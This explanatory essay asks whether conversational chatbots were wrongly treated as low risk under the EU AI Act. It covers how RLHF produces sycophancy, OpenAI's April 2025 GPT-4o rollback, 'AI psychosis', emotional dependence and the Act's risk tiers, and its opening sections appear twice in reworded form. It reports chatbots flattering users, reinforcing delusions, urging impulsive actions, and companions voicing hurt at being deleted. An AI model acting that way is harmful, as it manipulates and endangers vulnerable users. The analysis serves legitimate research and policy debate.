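# Were conversational chatbots wrongly assumed to be low risk?

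## Chatbots, the harms at issue, and how conversation might cause them

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, and people use them to draft letters, look things up, write software and, increasingly, talk about their own lives. When lawmakers began sorting AI systems by risk, most visibly in the European Union's AI Act, they left most chatbots outside the categories that carry strict duties and asked companies to do little more than tell users they were talking to a machine. Since then, families, doctors and journalists have linked chatbots to suicides, dependence on a machine for company, and delusions that grew over weeks of conversation, and dozens of lawsuits have followed. Whether the low ranking was wrong is partly a legal question and partly a psychological one, but both depend on how chatbots produce their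 replies.

### How a chatbot produces its replies

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, in a phase called pre-training. The pre-trained model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so a second phase, post-training, shapes how it answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure. OpenAI trains the pre-trained model on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning. In this step, the model produces responses to a prompt, "reward signals" score them, and an update makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written rules, and whether users like it. When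 the scores come from people's judgements, engineers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A finished product adds several things to the trained model. Hidden instructions (the system prompt) can give it a name, a manner and a persona. A memory store can carry facts about the user from one conversation to the next. The product also feeds the whole conversation so far back into the model as part of the text it must continue. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) stress this last point in *Technological folie à deux*, because it means that the same question can get one answer at the start of a conversation and a different one several hours later, even though the model itself has not changed.

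A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI product offered for any task, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. A companion chatbot is designed or marketed to act as a friend, partner or character, such as Replika or Character.AI. Users do not keep to these categories. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI companion as any system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. In the studies that Dohnány and colleagues collect, estimates of how common it is to use general-purpose chatbots for company, emotional support or personal advice range from 2 to 24 percent, probably in large part because definitions differ.

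Even the low end of that range would be a large number of people. In early November 2026, Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, up 200 million in two months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). The two counts are not directly comparable, because a monthly figure includes anyone who opened the app once that month, as 林 (2026) points out in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*. In the United States, 49 percent of people used chatbots in 2026, up from 33 percent in 2023, according to Pew surveys cited by Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026) in *The Parallel Consultation*.

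Figures for companion chatbots are older and rougher. Knox and colleagues cite reports from 2021 to 2024 of millions of active users each for Character.AI, Replika and the Chinese service XiaoIce, and a 2025 estimate by the nonprofit Common Sense Media that 52 percent of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month. These figures predate Character.AI's bankruptcy filing in October 2026. The company cited "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and kept its service running while it sought a buyer, according to its statement *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

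### Three harms, and three ways to be responsible for them

Self-harm covers suicide, suicide attempts and other injuries that people inflict on themselves. Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that is hard to stop and crowds out other relationships or activities, so heavy use alone does not qualify. Delusion reinforcement means chatbot replies that confirm or elaborate a user's false, fixed belief. Unlike the other two, it can be identified from a transcript alone, but finding it does not prove that the user got worse.

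Clinicians and journalists have settled on the phrase "AI psychosis" for the state the user may end up in. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, apply it to cases in which delusions appear or intensify alongside sustained chatbot use. They note that hallucinations and disordered thinking, common in psychotic illness, appear far less often in reports of these cases. The phrase is descriptive, and no psychiatric manual lists it as a diagnosis. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, state explicitly that they use it without making a causal claim.

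Causing a harm is different from worsening it or failing to prevent it. Suppose a woman comes to believe that her neighbours are spying on her, and has been discussing it with a chatbot every night. The chatbot caused the delusion if she would not have developed it without those conversations. It worsened the delusion if she would have developed it anyway, but would have held it less firmly, had it for a shorter time or seen a doctor earlier. It failed to prevent the harm if she would have been no better off without a chatbot, but a better-designed one would have steered her towards help.

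Knox and colleagues make a similar distinction in their definition of harm. They count a user as harmed if the user is worse off than they would have been either without the AI companion or with a more responsibly designed one. They also say that failing to benefit someone is not a harm. These two positions conflict in the kind of case common in the lawsuits, where a person in crisis typed something alarming and got an inadequate reply. The person may have fared no better without a chatbot, but a well-designed one might have saved their life. Many cases will therefore depend on which comparison a court or regulator adopts.

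### Why chatbots flatter

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Dohnány and colleagues trace it to the human raters whose judgements are used to train the model. People prefer information that fits what they already believe, reason towards comforting conclusions, and like those who resemble them. Training on their scores passes these preferences on to the model. The scores reflect how good it feels to be validated, but not the harm that bad validation does later and elsewhere.

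They call the general problem proxy failure. A thumbs-up stands in for several things people value in an answer, including accuracy, relevance, fairness and empathy. When developers optimise a system for thumbs-up ratings, it will drift away from the qualities those ratings were meant to measure. Academia has the same problem with citation counts. Changes that look benign can also start the drift. In one study they cite, training meant to make chatbots more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories, give false information and endorse users' mistaken beliefs. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite research in which popular frontier models validated users 50 percent more than humans did.

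The best-documented example is an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Users soon reported that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea they gave it and even supporting delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

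OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In a longer account on May 2, it said the update combined several changes, each of which had looked like an improvement when tested alone. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen the memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

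How the update passed review matters at least as much for regulation. It did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small group of users who got it in a live trial (an A/B test) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused on malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

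OpenAI's account is an early self-assessment. It includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes, and it does not count the people harmed. But it does show that a major developer's ordinary process, working more or less as designed, produced a model that the company described as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Users' approval helped the model get through that process.

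### From agreement to delusion

Almost two years earlier, in August 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard of Aarhus University suggested in a *Schizophrenia Bulletin* editorial that chatbots might bring on or worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. The argument, as summarised in PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis*, rested on a kind of cognitive dissonance, because the exchange feels like talking to a living person but the user knows it is a machine. Østergaard thought the danger was greater when the chatbot confirmed far-fetched ideas. In Kahlon and colleagues' reading, the technology's opacity added to the danger by leaving room for paranoia about what might be going on inside.

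The editorial illustrated this with invented cases, such as a user convinced that a foreign intelligence agency was spying through the chatbot, because nobody had yet verified a real one. Østergaard has called the original idea a gut feeling. Later, in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he said he was "quite certain" of a causal relationship, but that his personal opinion was uninteresting and the hypothesis had to be tested empirically. He asked for case reports by clinicians, interviews with patients, and experiments on volunteers.

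The 2023 hypothesis contains two possible causes of harm, which lead to different predictions. If the cause is dissonance, a convincingly human chatbot would carry some risk even if it never flattered anyone. If the cause is the chatbot's agreement with users, a less sycophantic model should be safer however human it sounds. *Speaking to no one* (2026) develops the dissonance explanation. It argues that most users are comfortable with a partner that seems attentive even though nobody is there. Isolated or distressed users may find this harder to bear, and may conclude that somebody is there after all, but constrained or suppressed.

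Most later writing has focused on chatbots' tendency to agree with users. In the usual account, which Olisaeloka and colleagues give most fully, a person starts using a chatbot for work or study, finds it helpful, comes to trust it, and moves on to personal or philosophical matters. At some point the user mentions a suspicion or a grand idea. The chatbot validates it and may add convincing detail, since language models also produce plausible falsehoods. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and states the belief more strongly in the next message. The model must continue a text that now includes that message, so its next reply starts from the stronger belief. As this repeats, often alongside lost sleep, the belief crowds out other concerns and neutral events start to seem full of personal meaning.

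Dohnány and colleagues call this bidirectional belief amplification and compare it to *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for two people sharing a delusion and reinforcing it in each other. In *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026) hypothesize that it has four components: an underlying vulnerability, exposure to the chatbot, validation, and repetition.

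Only one of these papers includes measurements of the loop. Dohnány and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, talk to each other for ten turns. One played an office worker whose team had not invited them to lunch, with a level of paranoia that varied from run to run. The other played a chatbot with one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated every message for paranoia on a scale from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, paranoia in each side's message predicted paranoia in the other side's next message. The coefficient was 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot, after controlling for the pairing, the position in the conversation and each side's own earlier level.

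I would not put much weight on those coefficients as evidence about people, and neither do the researchers.

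## Chatbots, the harms at issue, and how conversation might cause them

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, and people use them to draft letters, look things up, write software and, increasingly, talk about their own lives. When lawmakers began sorting AI systems by risk, most visibly in the European Union's AI Act, they left most chatbots outside the categories that carry strict duties and asked companies to do little more than tell users they were talking to a machine. Since then, families, doctors and journalists have linked chatbots to suicides, to dependence on a machine for company, and to delusions that grew over weeks of conversation. Dozens of lawsuits have followed. Whether lawmakers ranked the risk too low is partly a legal question and partly a psychological one, but both depend on how chatbots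 produce their replies.

### How a chatbot produces its replies

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, a phase called pre-training. The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers shape how it answers in a second phase, called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. It trains the pre-trained model on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning. In this step, the model produces responses to a prompt, a set of "reward signals" scores them, and an update makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the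 company's written rules, and whether users like it. When the scores come from people's judgements, engineers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A finished product adds several things to the trained model. Hidden instructions (the system prompt) can give it a name, a manner and a persona. A memory store can carry facts about the user from one conversation to the next. The product also feeds everything that either side has typed so far back into the model as part of the text it must continue. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) bases much of its argument on this last point. Because the text changes during a conversation, even though the model doesn't, the same question can get a different answer after several hours than it did at the start.

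A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI product that its maker offers for any task, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. A companion chatbot is designed or marketed as a friend, partner or character, such as Replika or Character.AI. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) instead defines an AI companion as any system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. People also turn to general-purpose chatbots for company, emotional support or personal advice. Estimates of how common this is range from 2 to 24 percent in the studies that Dohnány and colleagues collect, probably in large part because the studies define it differently.

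Even the bottom of that range would be a large number of people. In early November 2026, Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up 200 million in two months (IT之家, *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据*, 2026). Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users in August (SiliconANGLE, *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). The two counts are not directly comparable, because a monthly figure includes anyone who opened the app even once that month (林, *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*, 2026). In the United States, 49 percent of people used chatbots in 2026, up from 33 percent in 2023, according to Pew figures cited in *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026).

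Figures for companion chatbots are older and rougher. Knox and colleagues cite reports from 2021 to 2024 that Character.AI, Replika and the Chinese service XiaoIce each had millions of active users, and a 2025 Common Sense Media estimate that 52 percent of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month. In October 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", but kept its service running while it sought a buyer, according to the company's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

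### The harms, and what it means to cause them

Self-harm covers suicide, suicide attempts and other injuries people inflict on themselves. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that is hard to stop and crowds out other relationships or activities, so heavy use alone does not qualify. Delusion reinforcement means replies that confirm or elaborate on a user's fixed, false belief. A researcher can find such replies in a transcript without knowing what happened to the user, so finding them does not prove that the user got worse.

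Clinicians and journalists have adopted the phrase "AI psychosis" for the state the user may end up in. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, apply it to cases in which delusions appear or intensify alongside sustained chatbot use. They note that the reports describe hallucinations and disordered thinking far less often than delusions. The phrase does not correspond to any existing diagnosis, and Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, state explicitly that they use it without making a causal claim.

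A chatbot might cause a harm, worsen it, or fail to prevent it. Suppose a woman comes to believe that her neighbours are spying on her, and has been discussing it with a chatbot every night. The chatbot caused the delusion if she would not have developed it without those conversations. It worsened the delusion if she would have developed it anyway, but would have held it less firmly, held it for a shorter time, or seen a doctor sooner. It failed to prevent the harm if she would have been no better off without it, but a better-designed chatbot would have steered her towards help.

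Knox and colleagues make a similar distinction in their definition of harm. They compare the user's situation with two alternatives, one without the AI companion and one with a more responsibly designed companion, and count harm if the user is worse off than in at least one of them. They also hold that failing to benefit someone is not a harm. These positions are hard to reconcile when a person in crisis types something alarming and gets an inadequate reply. The person may be no worse off than they would have been without a chatbot, even though a well-designed one might have saved their life. A court or regulator has to choose a comparison before it can use the evidence to decide whether the chatbot caused harm.

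### Why chatbots flatter

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. Dohnány and colleagues trace it to the human raters whose judgements are used to train the model. Raters prefer information that fits what they already believe, reason towards comforting conclusions, and warm to those who resemble them. Training on their scores passes these preferences on to the model. An answer that validates the rater feels good immediately, but the harm from bad validation occurs later and elsewhere, so the scores never reflect it.

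They call the general problem proxy failure. A thumbs-up is a proxy for a mix of things people value in an answer (accuracy, relevance, fairness, empathy), and a system that developers optimise for the proxy will drift away from those values. Citation counts cause the same problem in academia. Changes that look benign can start the drift. In one study they cite, training meant to make chatbots more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories, give false information and endorse users' mistaken beliefs. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite research in which popular frontier models validated users 50 percent more than humans did.

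OpenAI documented one example in detail. On Thursday and Friday, April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. Users soon reported that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce this behavior, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

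OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on May 2, it explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement on its own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen the memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

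How the update passed review matters at least as much for regulation. The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live trial (an A/B test) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no pre-launch test measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused on malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

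OpenAI's account is an early self-assessment. It includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes, and it doesn't count how many people, if any, were harmed. But it does show that a leading developer's ordinary process actually produced a model that, by the company's own description, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that users' approval helped the model get through that process.

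### From agreement to delusion

Almost two years earlier, in August 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard of Aarhus University published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* suggesting that chatbots might bring on or worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis* summarizes his argument as resting on a kind of cognitive dissonance, in which the exchange feels like talking to something alive but the user knows it is a machine. He thought the danger was greater when the chatbot confirmed far-fetched ideas. There were no verified cases yet, so he illustrated the danger with invented ones, such as a user convinced that a foreign intelligence agency was spying through the chatbot.

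Østergaard has called the original idea a gut feeling. Later, in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he said he was "quite certain" of a causal relationship, but added that his own opinion was uninteresting and that the hypothesis needed empirical testing. He asked for case reports from clinicians, interviews with patients, and experiments on volunteers.

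The 2023 hypothesis combines two possible causes of harm, the dissonance and the chatbot's agreement with the user, and they lead to different predictions. If agreement causes the harm, a less sycophantic model should be safer however human it sounds. If the dissonance does, a chatbot with a convincingly human manner would carry some risk even if it never flattered anyone. *Speaking to no one* (2026) develops the dissonance explanation. It proposes that most users live comfortably with the gap between a seemingly attentive partner and the absence of anybody there. Isolated or distressed users may find the gap harder to bear, and may close it by deciding that somebody is there but constrained or suppressed.

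Most later writing has focused on chatbots' tendency to agree with users. The usual account, which Olisaeloka and colleagues give most fully, begins with ordinary use for work or study. The chatbot proves helpful, the user comes to trust it, and the conversation moves on to personal or philosophical matters. The user then mentions a suspicion or a grand idea. The chatbot validates it and may add convincing detail, since language models also produce plausible falsehoods. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and states the belief more strongly in the next message. Because that message is now part of the text the model must continue, the next reply starts from the stronger belief. As this repeats, often while the user is losing sleep, the belief crowds out other concerns and neutral events start to seem full of personal meaning.

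Dohnány and colleagues call this bidirectional belief amplification and compare it to *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) reduces it to four components (an underlying vulnerability, exposure to the chatbot, validation, and repetition) and presents this account as a hypothesis.

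Dohnány and colleagues also tried to measure the loop. They had two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, talk to each other for ten turns. One played an office worker whose team had not invited them to lunch, and the worker's level of paranoia varied from run to run. The other played a chatbot with one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated every message for paranoia on a scale from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, paranoia in one side's message predicted paranoia in the other side's next message. The coefficient was 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot, after controlling for the pairing, the position in the conversation and each side's own earlier level of paranoia.

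Those coefficients reveal little about people, as the researchers acknowledge. The same model wrote both the user's and the chatbot's messages and scored them, and some of the chatbots were told to feed paranoia. The simulation does support the chatbot's half of the loop, in which its replies shift towards the paranoia already in the transcript. The human half was still mostly conjecture well into 2026. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) included seven articles on AI psychosis, and six were conceptual.

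The loop should grow stronger in longer conversations. Dohnány and colleagues argue that results from developers' tests, which use short simulated conversations, may not carry over to real ones, which can span days. As the transcript grows, the user's own material makes up more of the text the model is continuing, and behaviour that no tester saw can emerge. Filters for overtly harmful output do little against a gradual deterioration in which no single message is alarming. Dohnány and colleagues also speculate that the disordered language of psychosis or mania may disrupt a model in much the same way as a deliberate attempt to defeat its safeguards. These arguments follow reasonably from how the models work, but they don't measure how fast safeguards weaken or in which products.

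### Attachment and the business of engagement

A user can come to depend on a chatbot without believing anything false. In the proposed explanation, the chatbot offers comfort without the risk of rejection or the need to give anything in return. A socially anxious person may come to prefer it to human company and see people less. They may then lose contact with those who might notice a crisis or contradict a bad idea, and be left with the chatbot as their main source of comfort. The chatbot's constant availability also reduces sleep, and sleep loss is itself a risk factor for psychosis.

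Product design can contribute to this. Knox and colleagues list engagement targets and commercial incentives among the likely causes of harmful traits in companions, and note that XiaoIce's developers explicitly optimised for engagement. One trait they examine is the lack of any natural end to the relationship. Replika users have described guilt at "abandoning" a companion by deleting it, and some companions have produced messages describing themselves as hurt by the prospect. Companies that make general-purpose chatbots can also have a commercial incentive to increase engagement. Advertising now helps pay for the free version of ChatGPT, and by August 2026 it was generating revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI says that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers, which may well be true, but the company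 would still earn more from people who talk longer.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their causal pathways are speculative, and one link looks weaker than the literature tends to assume. If attachment makes people easier to mislead, those who see a chatbot as conscious should be the most persuadable. But in a general-knowledge study that Dohnány and colleagues cite, the chatbot's perceived intelligence predicted changes of belief better than its perceived consciousness did.

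### Other explanations

Everything so far assumes that the chatbot influences the person, but the person's condition may also influence their chatbot use. People who are unwell, lonely or frightened have more reason than most to talk to something cheap that is available at three in the morning. Buck and Maheux's *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* found that people at elevated risk of psychosis were more likely to use generative AI for social and emotional support, and to describe a chatbot as a companion, friend, therapist or romantic partner. They also reported more delusion-like experiences. The survey was conducted at a single point in time, so its results fit this explanation but don't rule out the feedback loop. In a November 2025 survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, cited by Kahlon and colleagues, those who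 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had 1.89 times the odds of having recently discussed their mental health with a doctor, which also fits this explanation.

People with psychosis have worked the technology of the day into their delusions for over a century, as *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2026) notes, so chatbots may simply be supplying the theme for illnesses that would have developed anyway. Unlike earlier technologies such as satellites, however, chatbots reply to the user. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (2026) points to this responsiveness in natural language, which invites the user to see an agent behind the chatbot.

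Individual stories also have to be weighed against the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a population regardless of chatbot use. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100,000 has some psychiatric crisis each year. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 12,000 cases a year even if chatbots contributed to none of them, and many of those people would leave long and disturbing chat logs. A collection of such stories cannot show that crises are more common than they would be without chatbots.

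Some users say that chatbots help them. Kahlon and colleagues report that 19 people who had used chatbots for mental health support gave mostly positive accounts in a 2024 interview study, and that some found the advice life-changing. Interviewees also felt rejected by safety messages that interrupted them at their lowest point, and one began to self-censor to avoid the messages, so a stricter safeguard is not necessarily safer. In the survey of 12-to-21-year-olds, 91.7 percent of those who had sought advice rated it somewhat or very helpful. The investigators warned that these ratings might reflect flattery more than good advice. OpenAI's A/B test had the same problem, because users' approval doesn't show whether a response is good or only flattering.

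These accounts can be told apart, at least in principle, because they predict different things.

| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation causes or worsens harm | People whom researchers assign at random to heavier use, or to a more sycophantic chatbot, do worse | No difference between the groups, even among vulnerable people over long periods |
| Unwell people seek out chatbots | Symptoms come before heavy use, and the gap between users and non-users shrinks after adjustment for earlier illness | People with no earlier illness deteriorate after they start heavy use, more often than similar non-users |
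| Base rate | Users and comparable non-users have the same rate of harm | A clear excess among users |
| Chatbots help | Some users improve, and do worse when they lose access | No improvement beyond what users report about their own satisfaction |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Olisaeloka and colleagues think it equally plausible that existing vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then compounds the illness. If so, adjusting for users' current symptoms could remove part of the effect a study is meant to measure. A chatbot could also help many people slightly and harm a few badly, in which case a trial on healthy volunteers may show a small average benefit and miss the harm entirely. The April 2025 update came close to a natural experiment, since a vast number of people got a more flattering model for reasons unrelated to their health. But it lasted only days,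 and the spirals in the case reports usually take weeks.

### Three questions inside one

Asking whether lawmakers wrongly assumed that chatbots were low risk means asking three things, and the answers need not agree.

Whether the ranking was reasonable depends on what a diligent official could have read when lawmakers made it, not on later deaths and lawsuits. From August 2023, that reading included Østergaard's warning, which had no verified cases to support it.

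All later cases, surveys and experiments count in deciding whether today's evidence meets the test for high risk. The answer will depend largely on whether the test requires proof that chatbots cause harm in healthy people, or only that they worsen it in people who were already vulnerable.

A higher risk tier protects people only if its duties address the mechanism that causes the harm. OpenAI had already tested its April 2025 update with test sets, expert testers and a trial on real users, so a legal duty to test would have stopped the release only if it had required someone to measure sycophancy.

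## How risk-based laws ranked chatbots, and why

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, sorts AI systems into risk tiers, categories that fix how strict the duties on a system are. The first official review of the Act's lists, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), distinguishes four. (The Commission is the EU's executive and proposes its laws.)

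| Risk tier | What belongs in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Practices that Article 5 bans, such as harmful manipulation | Keep them off the market |
| High | AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices, and the stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as screening job applicants | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, incident reporting |
| Transparency | Systems that talk to people, deepfakes and others covered by Article 50 | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, or mark the content |
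| Minimal or none | Everything else, such as spam filters | None tied to the tier |

Chatbots belong in the Act's second-lowest tier. When the European Commission first presented the tiers, it called this one "limited risk" and used chatbots as its standard example. Under Article 50, as reproduced on the Commission's *Article 50* page, a provider (a company that puts a system on the market under its own name) must design any system that interacts directly with people so that they know they are dealing with AI. The Commission counts chatbots, AI agents and avatars among these systems, and the duty has applied since August 2, 2026. Many summaries of the Act put chatbots in the bottom tier, which is an understandable mistake because the duty is so light.

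A system can also be in two tiers at once. Article 50 applies on top of the high-risk duties, so a chatbot that a government uses to assess asylum claims must meet both sets of duties.

### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 text

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its impact assessment compared several approaches, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI systems. The Commission chose mandatory requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It expected 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to count as high-risk, and estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000.

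The proposal treated chatbots as a problem of deception. A person might mistake one for a human, so the provider had to make clear that it was a machine, and the user could then decide whether to continue. The European Commission still explains the rule this way, and its page on the transparency duties lists the risks as misinformation and manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception. Emotional dependence is a different problem, since it can develop in someone who was never deceived.

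Before the final text of June 2024, negotiators extended the proposed ban on manipulation from subliminal techniques to include "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. They also moved emotion recognition onto the high-risk list. The proposal had given it only a transparency duty, except in policing and border control. Lawmakers were therefore willing to move a technology up a tier, and in early 2023 they considered doing the same for text generators. The European Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, suggested listing systems that write complex texts without human oversight, because they worried about disinformation. The final Act left this out. Instead, it covers the models behind products like ChatGPT in a separate chapter, which puts duties on model developers alongside the four tiers.

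There had also been warnings about chatbots used for companionship before negotiators reached their political deal in December 2023. In February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In March, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, and that his widow blamed the chatbot for his death.

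The 2021 ranking is easy to defend given what officials knew at the time, but leaving it unchanged in December 2023 is somewhat harder to justify. One regulator's order and one family's account were good reasons to ask whether companion apps belonged in the same category as customer-service bots, but they did not prove that the apps were as dangerous as anything on the high-risk list.

### Why lawmakers kept the list short

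The EU AI Act's Annex III has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within each area count as high-risk. In education, for example, they include deciding who gets into a school, grading students and watching for cheating in exams.

In most of these uses, an institution judges people who often have no say and may not know that the system exists. A rejected loan applicant cannot opt out of the bank's scoring model, whereas in 2021 it must have seemed that anyone who disliked a chatbot could close the app. Ranking risks this way is sensible if the main worry is unaccountable power, which was the problem in many of the previous decade's AI scandals.

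Whether a system falls under one of these uses depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider states in instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the provider has to assess this before the product goes on sale. This lets a company work out its duties before it has any users, and lets a regulator check the answer against documents. If a law instead classified products by the harm they caused, it could do so only after people had been hurt.

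The list is also closed, so a use missing from it cannot count as high-risk under Annex III, however worrying it looks. The Commission says this keeps the rules proportionate and spares most AI systems a needless burden. The argument is strong for simple bots. If a shop's chatbot only tells customers when their parcels will arrive, requiring a risk-management system and a technical file would add costs without protecting anyone.

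But the Act could have treated parcel bots proportionately without putting companion apps in the same tier. Providers advertise companion apps as friends and partners, so an entry such as "AI systems intended to act as a companion" would have fitted the Act's method as well as the existing entries do. Companion apps are left out because the Act's closed list has no such entry, not because of the intended-purpose test that critics sometimes blame.

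The list also covers more than decisions about people. One entry covers AI systems intended to influence how people vote, provided that voters are directly exposed to the output. Lawmakers therefore accepted that conversation could be high-risk when its purpose was to change a vote, but they did not consider whether the same was true of conversation that might change whether someone sleeps, sees friends or wants to live.

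### What the list leaves out

Most listed uses produce something an inspector can examine on its own, such as a score, a ranking or an alert. Harm from a chatbot may build up over weeks, and a check of individual answers could miss it. This is a problem for any product-safety regime, not only the AI Act. Dependence also undermines the assumption that a dissatisfied user will leave.

People may use general-purpose chatbots in ways the provider did not intend. The Act calls foreseeable use outside the intended purpose "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but such use does not by itself put a product on the high-risk list. The word "misuse" is also a poor fit for someone who starts using ChatGPT for spreadsheets and later talks to it about a divorce.

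The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a tool like ChatGPT defines its intended purpose, and may therefore take on a provider's duties if the use is high-risk. This makes some sense for a company that uses ChatGPT to rank job applicants, but it does not protect a person who confides in it at home, because the Act's duties for users of AI do not cover personal, non-professional activity.

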